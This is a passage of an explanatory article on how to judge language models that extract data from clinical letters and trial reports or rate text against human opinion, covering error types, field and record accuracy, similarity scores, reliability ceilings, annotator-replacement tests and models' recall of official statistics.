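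The 99.65% for CMR-EXTR should be read with some caution because Yu and colleagues do not describe a separate human reference for the test reports. They trained the model on values that GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, had extracted one at a time, and they reviewed fewer than 1% of those values by hand. If GPT-OSS-20B also supplied the test values, the score partly measures how well CMR-EXTR imitates it.

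Some confusions can be detected without reference values, because many of the measurements depend on each other. The ejection fraction is the percentage of blood that a heart chamber pumps out with each beat. If the full chamber holds 150 ml and pumps out 90 ml, the ejection fraction must be 60%, so any other value means that at least one of the three is wrong. Yu and colleagues combined 22 such formulas into one score with two other checks, one for implausible values and one for values that changed when they ran the model again. Of 100 values that this score marked as doubtful, 42 were wrong, compared with 1 in 100 of the others.

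Researchers name errors differently, so error rates from different studies are hard to compare. In the earlier example, the model copied the haemoglobin at discharge, 10.3, instead of the value on arrival, 10.8. Under Yu and colleagues' definitions, this error is a confusion, but it is also inexact because the two values are within 10% of each other.

Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, sort errors into missing, incorrect, fabricated and other. If a model extracts the wrong number from a letter, they would label the error incorrect, while Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, would count it as a hallucination with an incorrect value, even though the number is in the letter. Oami and colleagues would call an invented penicillin allergy a fabrication, but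 Yu and colleagues' list has no type for it.

### Why numbers are harder in clinical trials

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. Both require somebody to copy data out of the articles, and language models have often done this task worse for numbers than for text.

In three studies, language models did worse on numbers or results than on text or background information. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, had OpenAI's o3 extract data from five new trials of an insomnia therapy. It got 81.7% of the text values right and 74.2% of the numbers. Oami and colleagues tested three models from 2024 on 36 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Depending on the model, 82% to 92% of the background information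 was free of error, but only 28% to 81% of the results were. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak tested models on 58 trials. The models found 21% to 76% of the statistical results and 52% to 84% of the general information about each study.

The scoring rules explain part of this gap. Kataoka and colleagues required numbers to match exactly, but had two people judge whether text meant the same as the reference. Some of their reference values were not in the articles, because the reviewers had obtained them from the trials' authors. Oami and colleagues accepted background information as free of error if about 80% of it was right, but required results to be entirely correct.

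The rest of the gap probably comes from having to find the right number. A heart scan report normally gives one ejection fraction, next to its name. A trial of an anaemia treatment might report average haemoglobin for two groups at three times, once for all patients and once for those who completed the treatment. The article then contains twelve averages, and only one belongs in the field. The others look equally plausible, so a range check would accept them.

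Sometimes the right number isn't in the article and has to be calculated. If a trial reports an average of 10.5 for 40 women and 11.5 for 60 men, the average for all the patients is 11.1, because there are more men. In the study by Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, one error was listing separate bone density values where the field needed their combined average. In a different kind of error, one model gave 32 as the size of a control group that had 17 patients.

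However, such wrong values made up only 10.3% of the errors counted, while missing values made up 87.8%. One reason for the missing values may be that the general prompt did not specify which results the meta-analysis needed. With prompts written for each medical topic, which included a list of the outcomes to extract, the share of statistical results that Gemini found rose from 44.5% to 76.0%.

Comparing numeric fields within a single study gives better evidence because the same matching rule applies to each field. Kataoka and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on ten trials of psoriasis treatments. It gave the correct number of patients randomised for all ten trials, but the correct number analysed for only two. The number analysed is harder to extract because patients drop out and articles may report several analyses.

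*Abnormal head movements in neurological conditions* (Al-Dabet, Turaev and Zaki, 2026) found a similar contrast with newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One author checked 112 extracted records, each describing a group of patients, against the original papers. The number of patients was right in all 112, but the frequency of the head movements was right in only 38 of the 54 records that gave one, because the models tended to assign a figure for the whole study, or from other literature, to a particular subgroup.

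Text fields can also be harder to extract than numbers. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of children who needed a second operation on a torn knee ligament. Both models were fully correct on 85.7% of the outcome fields, even though an average counted as correct only if the model also gave every measure of spread in the article. Both were fully correct on 68.8% of the fields describing the second operation, such as the type of graft and how the surgeon fixed it. Most errors were omissions of small details. With only eight studies, the exact percentages mean little.

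The attribute type alone is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a field is:

| Attribute type | Field with a good result | Field with a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Dates in ultrasound reports: 97.3% correct | Date of distant relapse: 11 of 52 matched |
| Numeric | Patients in a group: 112 of 112 correct | Frequency of head movements: 38 of 54 correct |
| Numeric | Patients randomised: 10 of 10 correct | Patients analysed: 2 of 10 correct |

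Before the check, the hospital could ask, for each field, how many values in a typical letter could be mistaken for the right one and whether the letter gives the value in the form the table needs. For example, haemoglobin on arrival is riskier than it looks if most letters also give haemoglobin at discharge.

### One wrong field in a record

Field accuracy is the share of all values that are correct. Record accuracy is the share of records in which every field is correct. If each of k fields is correct with probability p, and errors in different fields are independent, the expected record accuracy is pᵏ. With 99% field accuracy, this gives:

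| Fields per record | Expected record accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 82% |
| 52 | 59% |
| 185 | 16% |

Errors are seldom independent, because a confusing letter tends to cause several at once. Record accuracy is then higher than the formula predicts. For CMR-EXTR, the formula gives 0.9965⁵², or about 83%, but 197 of the 220 reports (89.55%) had no errors, because the 40 errors fell in only 23 reports. With the schema enforced, GPT-OSS-20B got 96.07% of the values right but only 49.09% of the reports entirely right.

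If a record has 20 fields and field accuracy is 99%, record accuracy must be between 80% and 99%, even if errors are not independent. It is 80% if no record has more than one error, and 99% if every record with an error is wrong in all 20 fields. The checker needs the per-record results to find where in this range a model lies.

Clustered errors also make an average less useful for planning the review. In the endometriosis study, gpt-oss:20b had an average accuracy of 86.0%, but a few reports fell below 65%, with more than 60 wrong fields each. These reports had unusual formatting or contained many negated or conditional findings. A reviewer who expects a few errors per page may not check such a report carefully enough.

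Li, Deslandes and colleagues suggest that a smaller model with steadier results might sometimes be more practical. However, the steadier models scored only 79% to 81%, so they made about 10 more errors per report on average. The study did not measure how long the reviews would take.

Record accuracy counts errors even in fields that nobody will use. If a study needs only the admission date and the haemoglobin, the hospital should calculate the share of letters in which both are correct.

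### What the average leaves out

An overall field accuracy depends mostly on the attribute type with the most fields. In the endometriosis table, 157 of the 184 fields were categories. Weighted by the number of fields, gpt-oss:20b's accuracies on the four attribute types average 78.3%, and getting every date wrong would have lowered this average by only about one point. The simple average of the four is 86.8%. The published overall figure of 86.0% is closer to the simple average, although Li, Deslandes and colleagues say they averaged over fields, and they don't explain the difference.

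Kataoka and colleagues' study had 58 numeric fields and only 9 text fields, so o3's overall accuracy (75.3%) was close to its accuracy on numbers (74.2%). The same model would have scored higher overall on a table of mostly text fields.

A good overall score can also hide a weak field. Al-Dabet and colleagues report an overall F1 score of 92.6%, but movement frequency made up 15 of the 29 wrong values they found, though only 54 of the 610 values they checked for correctness. Someone studying tremor would need the frequencies most, and could not tell from the overall score how often they were wrong.

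The share of fields that should stay empty can reverse which method scores higher. Kataoka and colleagues compared two ways of using GPT-4o. The first extracted all the fields at once. The second worked through them in groups of four and tried again wherever it had found nothing. On the ten psoriasis trials, which had few empty fields, the extra attempts found missing values, and the second method scored 96.3%, against 84.4% for the first. On the larger set of insomnia trials, the second method's accuracy for numbers was 54.9%, against 72.3% for the first. There the extra attempts produced false values, and the method left empty only 2.76% of the fields that should have been empty.

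The definition of success can also raise an overall figure. Vivekanantha and colleagues emphasise that at least one of their two models was fully correct in 95.1% of the 384 fields, but their table gives 339 such fields, or 88.3%. Neither figure is the accuracy a user would get, because someone would still have to decide which model was right whenever the two differed. GPT-5.2 alone was fully correct in 328 fields, or 85.4%.

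### One score for a mixed record

Some measures give partial credit for near misses and combine all the fields into one score. John Gower proposed a well-known version in 1971. For a numeric field, the similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the absolute difference to the column's range. For an unordered category, it is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For an ordered category, the checker can number the levels and treat them as a numeric field. The score is the average similarity across fields, optionally weighted.

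Suppose a model made several errors when filling in Mrs K.'s record. Haemoglobin across the whole table ranges from 6 to 16 g/dL, and the admissions cover one year.

| Field | Reference | Model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin on arrival | 10.8 | 10.3 | 1 − 0.5/10 = 0.95 |
| Pain on arrival | severe | moderate | 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 |
| Discharged to | rehabilitation clinic | rehabilitation clinic | 1 |
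| Date of admission | 4 March | 3 April | 1 − 30/365 = 0.92 |
| Penicillin allergy | *(empty)* | *(empty)* | left out |

The score is 0.88, although three of the four values are wrong. The haemoglobin is from the wrong day and the date has its day and month swapped, but both errors are small compared with the ranges of their columns. Gower designed his measure to find similar cases in a dataset, and for that purpose two patients admitted 30 days apart are alike. When the measure is used to check copied values, giving credit for close values hides errors. It also leaves out any field that is empty on either side, so a model would not be penalised for omitting the haemoglobin.

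*Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) describes software that lets the checker choose a comparison rule and a weight for each field, and that also handles lists and nested records. By default, it gives full credit when both sides lack a value and none when only one side has a value. One of its built-in rules for numbers calculates similarity as 1 / (1 + difference), so the result depends on the unit. Haemoglobin values of 10.3 and 10.8 g/dL have a similarity of 0.67, but the same values in grams per litre, 103 and 108, have a similarity of 0.17. A checker who uses this rule for both haemoglobin and age would in effect give the two fields different weights without choosing them.

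Other scores treat the whole output as a tree, in which each field is a branch, and measure how many changes would turn one tree into the other. STED, a score that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *STED and Consistency Scoring*, developed for comparing repeated answers from the same model, also takes account of meaning. They tested it on JSON files that they had altered in known ways:

| Alteration | Average STED score |
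|---|---|
| Harmless rewording of values | 0.981 |
| Changes that altered the meaning of values | 0.954 |
| The same fields grouped under new headings | 0.000 |

The zero is deliberate, since software that expects the old layout would fail on the new one. But a file with every value right can then score far lower than a file with false values. In Wang and colleagues' results, half of the files with altered meaning scored above 0.961, while some harmless rewordings scored as low as 0.918. Any threshold for detecting changes in meaning would therefore misjudge many files, which casts doubt on their argument that the gap between 0.981 and 0.954 is enough to set one. *Structure-BiEval* (2026) scores the nesting and the content separately, which avoids mixing the two problems.

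### When one number is useful

A single number is convenient for comparing many versions of the same system on the same documents with the same rules. Drchal uses his score this way, in a program that tries out many prompts automatically and needs one number for each rather than a table of results. The score also comes with a list of the errors that lowered it, ranked by how much correcting each one would raise it, which shows which fields are responsible.

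An overall score is a poor basis for deciding whether to use the data, because that decision depends on particular fields and the particular errors in them. It is also a poor guide to accuracy on a table with a different mix of attribute types or a different proportion of empty fields. A report that gives an overall score should also give the accuracy of each field, separately count cases where both the generated and reference values are missing, and state whether the score weights fields or attribute types equally.

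## How is a model judged when the reference is human opinion?

The doctor wrote in the letter that Mrs K. was in "a great deal of pain" but gave no number. If the hospital wants a rating from 0 to 10, it can ask several nurses to read the letter and average their ratings. Other nurses would have given a different average, so a model whose rating differs from the average isn't necessarily wrong. Psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades because they often collect people's ratings of words. Much of the evidence about language models comes from those collections.

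### How researchers collect ratings

Word norms are average ratings of words on a property such as concreteness, which is how far people can use their senses to perceive what a word names. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, describe 14 sets of norms. For concreteness, at least 25 people rated each of about 37,000 English words from 1 to 5. For arousal, 1,827 people rated how exciting or calming 13,915 words are.

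The wording of the question determines what the average rating means. Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026), in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, had 304 people in the United States rate 316 descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline". Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it is that someone would say a woman, a man or a non-binary person has this attribute. That question measures which associations people know about, whether or not they share them. Nobody rated the same description for two genders, because direct comparison could have influenced the answers. Each average came from about 17 ratings.

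Researchers usually ask a model the same question people were asked and tell it to answer with a number only. Details such as the direction of the scale can still spoil the comparison. In the arousal study, 1 meant excited and 9 meant calm, but the published norms run the other way. Kriegmair and Wulff used the original wording and then reversed the models' ratings. Otherwise, a good model's ratings would have correlated negatively with people's.

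If a model rates a whole list of words in one conversation, its earlier answers can influence the later ones. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, recommend a separate request for each word. They suggest testing for this influence by having the model rate the list in two different orders. A correlation below 0.96 between the two sets of ratings probably means the order matters.

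A single whole-number rating also loses information. If a model answers 3 with 60% probability and 4 with 40% probability, its average rating is 3.4. Kriegmair and Wulff asked for each rating five times and averaged the answers. Compared with taking only the most likely answer, this raised the correlation with human norms for all ten of their models, by 0.032 on average.

A number in a model's response isn't always a rating. In the gender study, several models' responses objected to the question, for example by pointing out that non-binary people can have any eye shape, and some expressed the objection by giving 1, the lowest rating. A program that reads only the number would record such an objection as a strong opinion.

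### Why noise limits the correlation

Suppose that each nurse's pain rating is the sum of two parts. One is the average that an unlimited number of nurses would give the letter, and the other is that nurse's own noise. The reliability of an average over k nurses is the share of its variation between letters that is not noise:

reliability = σ²(records) / (σ²(records) + σ²(noise) / k)

A perfect model would give the noise-free average for every letter, so the share of variation it explained in the nurses' averages would equal their reliability. That share is the squared correlation, so the highest attainable correlation, called the reliability ceiling, is the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling is 0.89.

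The following table assumes that one nurse's noise is as large as the real differences between letters.

| Nurses averaged | Reliability | Highest attainable correlation | Correlation of one further nurse with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

A model that correlates at 0.75 with the average rating of four nurses is well below the ceiling of 0.89 but does better than a typical nurse. Dividing 0.75 by 0.89 gives about 0.84, an estimate of the model's correlation with the noise-free average. The same model would correlate at about 0.82 with the average rating of 24 nurses. Correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are therefore hard to compare unless the studies also report the reliability.

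The checker can estimate reliability by splitting the raters at random into two halves, averaging the ratings within each half and correlating the two sets of averages. This split-half correlation r is the reliability of a panel half the size, and 2r / (1 + r) converts it to the reliability of the full panel. In the example with four nurses, the two pairs would correlate at 0.67, which gives a reliability of 0.80.

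Leave-one-rater-out correlation instead measures how well a typical person does. The checker correlates each nurse's ratings with the average of the other nurses' ratings and averages the results, which gives about 0.61 here. Exceeding this baseline is less impressive than it sounds, because a single nurse's ratings contain that nurse's noise, and a model that always gives roughly the average opinion doesn't have that disadvantage.

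Wan and colleagues used both baselines to judge 16 models. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, with an average correlation of 0.669, and the worst was GPT-OSS-20B, with 0.173. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. People's ratings were least consistent for non-binary people, so the baselines were lowest there. Relative to these baselines, the models did worst on men.

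The formula treats every difference between raters as noise, which may be wrong. If nurses on one ward rate pain by what patients say and nurses on another rate it by how patients move, the average may not match any nurse's opinion. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the lower agreement about non-binary people may reflect raters' different ideas rather than poor measurement.

### Correlations with published norms

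In *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, Conde, González and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on seven properties from the Glasgow norms, a set of human ratings of 5,553 English words. The models agreed with people better on arousal, pleasantness, concreteness, familiarity and how easily a word brings an image to mind than on dominance (how much control a word suggests) and whether a word seems masculine or feminine. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did best overall. Conde and colleagues consider 0.8 to 1.0 the ideal range for agreement, and most of the models had room for improvement.

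Correlations were much lower on the Lancaster norms, for which people rated how strongly they experience a thing through each sense. Conde and colleagues suggest that this is because models trained mostly on text lack the bodily experience behind these ratings. The distribution of the ratings may also lower the correlations. Most words have nothing to do with taste or smell, so nearly all their ratings for these senses are close to 0, and the order of those ratings is mostly noise. For these two senses, Pearson's correlation was considerably higher than Spearman's, which uses only the ranks and so gives these tiny differences more weight.

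In their guide to norming, Conde and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.8 between a model's ratings of word familiarity and people's, which rose to 0.9 after they trained models further on human ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff tested ten models whose weights are public and found lower average correlations with human norms, ranging from 0.48 to 0.67. Some published norms may have been in a model's training data, which would make its ratings look better than they are.

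A result for one model may not hold for another, even if their average correlations are similar. Kriegmair and Wulff separated the variation in 74.9 million ratings into several parts. One part was how each model consistently rated particular words differently from other models, apart from any general tendency to rate high or low. It accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for gender. Switching models halfway through a list of words could therefore introduce differences that look like differences between the words.

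Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, derived ratings from a model's internal representations instead of asking the model for them. They compared ratings from Meta's LLaMA3-70B with people's ratings on 52 scales, such as animals by speed or clothing by age. To rate animals by size, for example, they subtracted the model's representation of an ant from that of a whale and placed every other animal along the resulting line. Across the 52 scales, the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.817. The correlation exceeded 0.5 on 48 scales and was lowest for clothing by age.

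The human ratings had a median split-half reliability of 0.954. Xu and colleagues report that correcting for this raised the median correlation from 0.817 to 0.871. The square-root rule gives a smaller increase, to 0.817 / √0.954 = 0.836. The reported figure may still be right, because the median of 52 corrected correlations can differ from a corrected median, but the uncorrected 0.817 is safer to quote.

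Choices also have a ceiling. In the same study, people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. People often choose differently, so Xu and colleagues estimated that no model could match more than about 67.7% of individual choices. LLaMA3-70B's representations matched 52.4%, compared with a third for guessing.

### The right order on the wrong scale

Correlation ignores differences in scale, so a model's ratings can correlate perfectly with human ratings and still be useless for a decision. If nurses rate pain from 0 to 10 and the model's rating is always 4 plus a fifth of their average, all its ratings lie between 4 and 6, and a hospital that reviews every patient the model rates 8 or more will review no one.

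Among the Glasgow words, people rated "bicycle" 6.81 for concreteness and "bid" 3.42, a gap of 3.39. Conde and colleagues report ratings of 4.73 and 4.50 from Llama-3.2-3B, a gap of 0.23. GPT-4o gave 7 and 2.96, a gap of 4.04. Both models put the words in the same order as people did, so on this pair they have the same rank correlation with the human ratings.

Models' ratings were also compressed in the gender study, falling mostly between 3 and 5, while people used the whole scale more evenly. Wan and colleagues therefore reported the root mean squared error alongside the correlation, since one can change without the other. For non-binary people, Qwen2.5-14B trained to follow instructions had an error of 0.77 points, compared with 1.55 without that training, but the correlation was 0.56 for both versions.

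If the order is right and only the scale is wrong, the hospital can correct the ratings. It fits a line that predicts the nurses' averages from the model's ratings on a sample of letters, then applies it to the rest. This also stretches the model's random errors, so it works poorly for a model like Llama-3.2-3B if the small gaps between its ratings are mostly noise. Rescaling cannot correct individual blunders. On the Lancaster scale from 0 to 5, people rated "lemon" 4.45 for taste and GPT-4o rated it 4.49, but Gemma-2-9B rated it 0.01.

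### Leaving out one annotator at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model may take over work from human annotators. Correlations do not answer this question. They recommend using at least three annotators, who usually label 50 to 100 items each.

Suppose three nurses, Anna, Ben and Carla, and a model each sort the same 100 letters into the four pain categories. The checker leaves out Anna and counts, for each letter, how many of the other two nurses chose the model's category and how many chose Anna's. The model wins the letter if its count is at least as high as Anna's, and Anna wins if hers is at least as high as the model's, so both win when they tie. For numeric ratings, the checker instead compares how far the model's rating and Anna's rating are from Ben's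 and Carla's.

Suppose the model is closer on 12 letters, Anna is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties as wins for both, the model wins 82% of the letters and Anna wins 88%. Calderon and colleagues call these shares advantage probabilities.

The next step makes an allowance for cost. Because a model is cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues subtract a margin ε from Anna's share. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The test statistic is

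t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average difference between Anna's wins and the model's (0.06), s is the standard deviation of the differences (0.55) and n is the number of letters. With a margin of 0.2, t is −2.56 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.006, so the model beats Anna. With a margin of 0.1, t is −0.73 and the p-value is about 0.23, so it doesn't. The same answers thus pass if Anna counts as an expert and fail if she counts as a crowd worker.

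The checker repeats the comparison leaving out Ben, then leaving out Carla instead. Three tests give three chances of a false win, so Calderon and colleagues apply the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction. It keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins at 5% or less, even when the tests depend on each other, as they do here. With three nurses, the thresholds are about 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. If the p-values are 0.006, 0.030 and 0.200, the model beats two nurses without the correction but only one with it.

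The winning rate is the share of annotators the model beats, which is one in three here. Calderon and colleagues accept a model if its winning rate is at least one half, so this model fails. To compare several models, they recommend the average advantage probability instead, because it does not depend on the margin and can take more than a few values.

The test covered ten datasets and six models from 2024 or earlier. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one form of the instructions. The table shows five of the datasets, each with a strong model given no worked examples.

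| Task | Annotators | How often two people agreed | Model | Model's match with the majority | Margin | Winning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 33% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39% | 0.1 | 0.5 (pass) |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 69% | GPT-4o | 63% | 0.2 | 0.75 (pass) |
| Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 66% | GPT-4o | 68% | 0.2 | 0 (fail) |
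| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained annotators | 79% | GPT-4o | 80% | 0.15 | 1.0 (pass) |
| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 86% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 0.1 | 0.9 (pass) |

Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the word task although it matched the majority on only 39% of the word pairs, because people agreed with each other even less. GPT-4o failed the conversation task despite a 68% match, most likely because of the sample size. Its average advantage probability was 0.77 on both the conversation task and the emotional support task, and the margin was the same, but each expert had judged about 82 conversations compared with about 640 emotional support answers. A failed test may therefore mean only that the sample was too small.

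A model can also pass because one answer dominates. When experts rated the factual consistency of summaries, 89% of their scores were 5 out of 5. Mistral 7B passed this part of the test because its scores were similarly concentrated at 5, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Across all aspects of the summaries, the correlation between Mistral's scores and people's was 0.12. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight.

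The choice of margin is the weakest part of the procedure. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. The suggested margin is widest for replacing experts, because they cost the most. Cost is a fair reason to accept somewhat worse labels, but passing with a wide margin doesn't show that the labels are equally good. Passing also means only that the model could replace one nurse in the group. If the hospital replaces all three with the model, it loses the benefit of averaging over several people.

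### Replacing one person in a group

An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference because the sample is small, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a model and a person are interchangeable. In equivalence testing, the checker sets a margin, assumes that the real difference is larger than this margin, and accepts equivalence only if the data make that assumption implausible. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is above the lower limit and the other to show that it is below the upper limit. Both tests must be significant, so the larger p-value determines the result.

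*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* applies this to Krippendorff's alpha. The researchers calculated alpha for a group of people, replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, and recalculated it. They repeated this on 300 random resamples of the items. They set the margin to a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people.

The researchers used 100 items from each of two datasets. In MovieLens, people rate films from 1 to 5, and each group had 19 people. In PolitiFact, crowd workers rated the truth of politicians' statements on a three-level scale, and each group had 43 people. As a control, the researchers also replaced people with random answers.

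| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by GPT-4o mini | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random answers | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Deciding p-value, GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Deciding p-value, random answers | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed on MovieLens and failed on PolitiFact. The researchers attribute the difference to the tasks. Opinions about films are widely shared and well covered in a model's training text, whereas fact-checking requires knowledge and evidence. On PolitiFact, GPT-4o mini mostly avoided the verdicts "true" and "false".

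The control casts doubt on this explanation, because random answers came closer to passing on PolitiFact than GPT-4o mini did. The workers agreed so little that replacing one of them with random answers lowered alpha by only 0.008, far less than the margin. Larger groups make this problem worse, since the researchers' derivation shows that one replacement has less effect as the group grows. The margin was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 across repetitions. When the two groups of people happen to have almost the same alpha, the margin is close to zero and hardly anything can pass. GPT-4o mini's failure on PolitiFact is therefore weak evidence about its ability to check facts.

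The pass on MovieLens is more convincing because random answers clearly failed there, but the p-value of 0.004 is probably too low. It fell as the researchers resampled the same 100 films more times, even though this adds no new information about the films.

### Texts that divide people and models alike

A low agreement score may reflect the texts or the instructions rather than the annotators. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) investigated this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using yes-or-no questions from 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. They labelled 100 texts from each study themselves, without discussing difficult cases. Thirteen models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks (written rules for assigning labels).

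The three people agreed almost perfectly on negative campaigning (alpha = 0.869) and no better than chance on emotive rhetoric (alpha = −0.022). Nakamura and colleagues divided the studies into two groups of seven by how well the people agreed.

| | Studies with higher human agreement | Studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people (without Mistral 7B, the oldest model) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
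| Models' match with one person when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' match with one person when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among the models when all three people agreed | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among the models when the people were split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows give 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This value is 0 when all models agree and 0.5 when they are evenly divided. The models disagreed with each other about three times as much on texts that also divided the people.

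Experts also disagreed about difficult texts. For two of the studies, Nakamura and colleagues recruited political scientists who worked on the topic and gave them 20 texts each. Pairs of experts agreed 93% of the time on the texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on those where the models agreed least. The texts came from these two extremes, so the difference would be smaller on ordinary texts.

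Clearer instructions improved agreement. The three people had reached an alpha of 0.27 using a codebook about whether advisers discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote it with sharper definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When everybody labelled the same texts again, alpha among the people rose to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Some of the people's improvement may have come from writing the new rules themselves. The models' improvement is better evidence that the rules were clearer, because the models had only the written text.

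Some clear rules raise agreement but lower validity. For example, telling everyone to answer "no" whenever a text is unclear mixes unclear texts with real negatives.

### Whose label counts?

Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume a model is wrong when its label differs from a human's. Careful readers can understand the same text differently, so some texts have no single correct label. Recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and their disagreements fall on the same texts. The researchers recommend using disagreement between models to choose which texts people review, and calculating bounds on later estimates to account for the texts that remain ambiguous.

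The argument is sound for a single disputed text. If one nurse reads "a great deal of pain" as severe and the model reads it as moderate, the disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. The argument is a much weaker reason to trust a whole column, because a model can match people without being right. Two coders who are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and who make their mistakes independently, agree on 68% of texts. A model that is right 80% of the time, with mistakes independent of theirs, also agrees with each of them on 68%. Equal agreement therefore suggests that the model is about as good as these coders, who may not be good enough. On emotive rhetoric, the three people agreed on only 53.3% of texts, so matching them would not show that a model codes it well. Agreement between people also isn't an upper limit on a model's agreement with them, since a perfect model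 would agree with a coder who is right 80% of the time on 80% of texts.

An expert had already judged the truth of every statement in PolitiFact. A model that always gave the expert's verdict would answer quite differently from a crowd with an alpha of 0.098. It could fail a test of whether it blends in with the crowd because it was more accurate.

Weak annotators also make these tests easier to pass. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could choose poor annotators on purpose, and they ask that every result be published with the agreement among its annotators. Nakamura and colleagues used no annotator training, trial round or discussion, and they say that a trained team would probably have agreed more. With their revised codebook, the people agreed more, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse. A model that seems interchangeable with people under vague instructions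 may therefore fall behind once the instructions are good.

Agreement also hides shared misreadings. If a letter describes a patient as widowed, the nurses and the model may all conclude that she lives alone, although she lives with her daughter. Agreement among thirteen models is less reassuring than agreement among thirteen independent readers, because the models learn from much of the same text and may make the same mistakes. Checking only the texts on which models disagree would miss the errors they all make.

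The codebooks in the political science study are another possible source of shared mistakes, because GPT-5.5 helped to draft them from the published articles and everyone then followed the same drafts. Nakamura and colleagues checked the drafts against the articles. They also repeated the analysis for three papers with the original, more detailed codebooks and got similar results. In three studies they compared their labels with those of the original coders, and disagreed with them no more than with each other. That standard was easy to meet in the study with an alpha of 0.27, where their agreement with each other was low.

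Whether human labels should take precedence depends on what the column is meant to record. Word norms record how people respond to words, so the average human answer is correct by definition, apart from sampling error. Even if every model rated "lemon" as unrelated to taste, the norm would not change. A codebook field records whether a rule applies to a text, so a human label is only evidence, and the coder may have made a mistake. The person who wrote the rule has the best claim to settle a dispute, because they know what distinction they wanted to make.

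For Mrs K., the hospital could decide that "a great deal of pain" counts as severe, add this to the instructions, and have the nurses and the model rate the letters again. This would make the labels more consistent, but they would still describe the doctors' wording rather than the patients' pain.

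## What changes when the values come from the model's memory?

Suppose the hospital adds the population of each patient's home town to the table, so that it can compare patients from villages with patients from cities. The model has to recall or estimate this figure because the letters don't give it. The hospital can therefore check it only against another source, usually an official one.

### Capitals and fertility rates

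Models recall some kinds of fact far better than others. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, asked Claude Opus 5 6,689 questions in English about the 54 countries of Africa:

| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 689 | 95.8% |
| Politics | 642 | 97.7% |
| Official statistics | 5,358 | 26.0% |

The statistics covered subjects such as fertility, mortality and the economy. A program fetched the reference values from databases of the World Bank and the DHS Program, which supports household health surveys. The judge model accepted rounded figures, so strict matching does not explain the 26.0%.

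Afolabi and colleagues blame the format in which these figures are published. All of them are public, but they are in tables in PDF reports, and models learn mostly from prose. A country's capital is named in many sentences, while its infant mortality rate may appear in only a few tables. If this explanation is right, training on more ordinary text would help little, but giving the model the official tables would help a lot. They leave testing this to future work.

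Their data also cannot show whether models get a fact wrong because it is obscure or because it is a number. They asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria in five languages. The models correctly answered 59.8% of the eleven questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for, and 8.6% of the questions from a 2024 health survey. Those eleven are also the only questions whose answers are not numbers.

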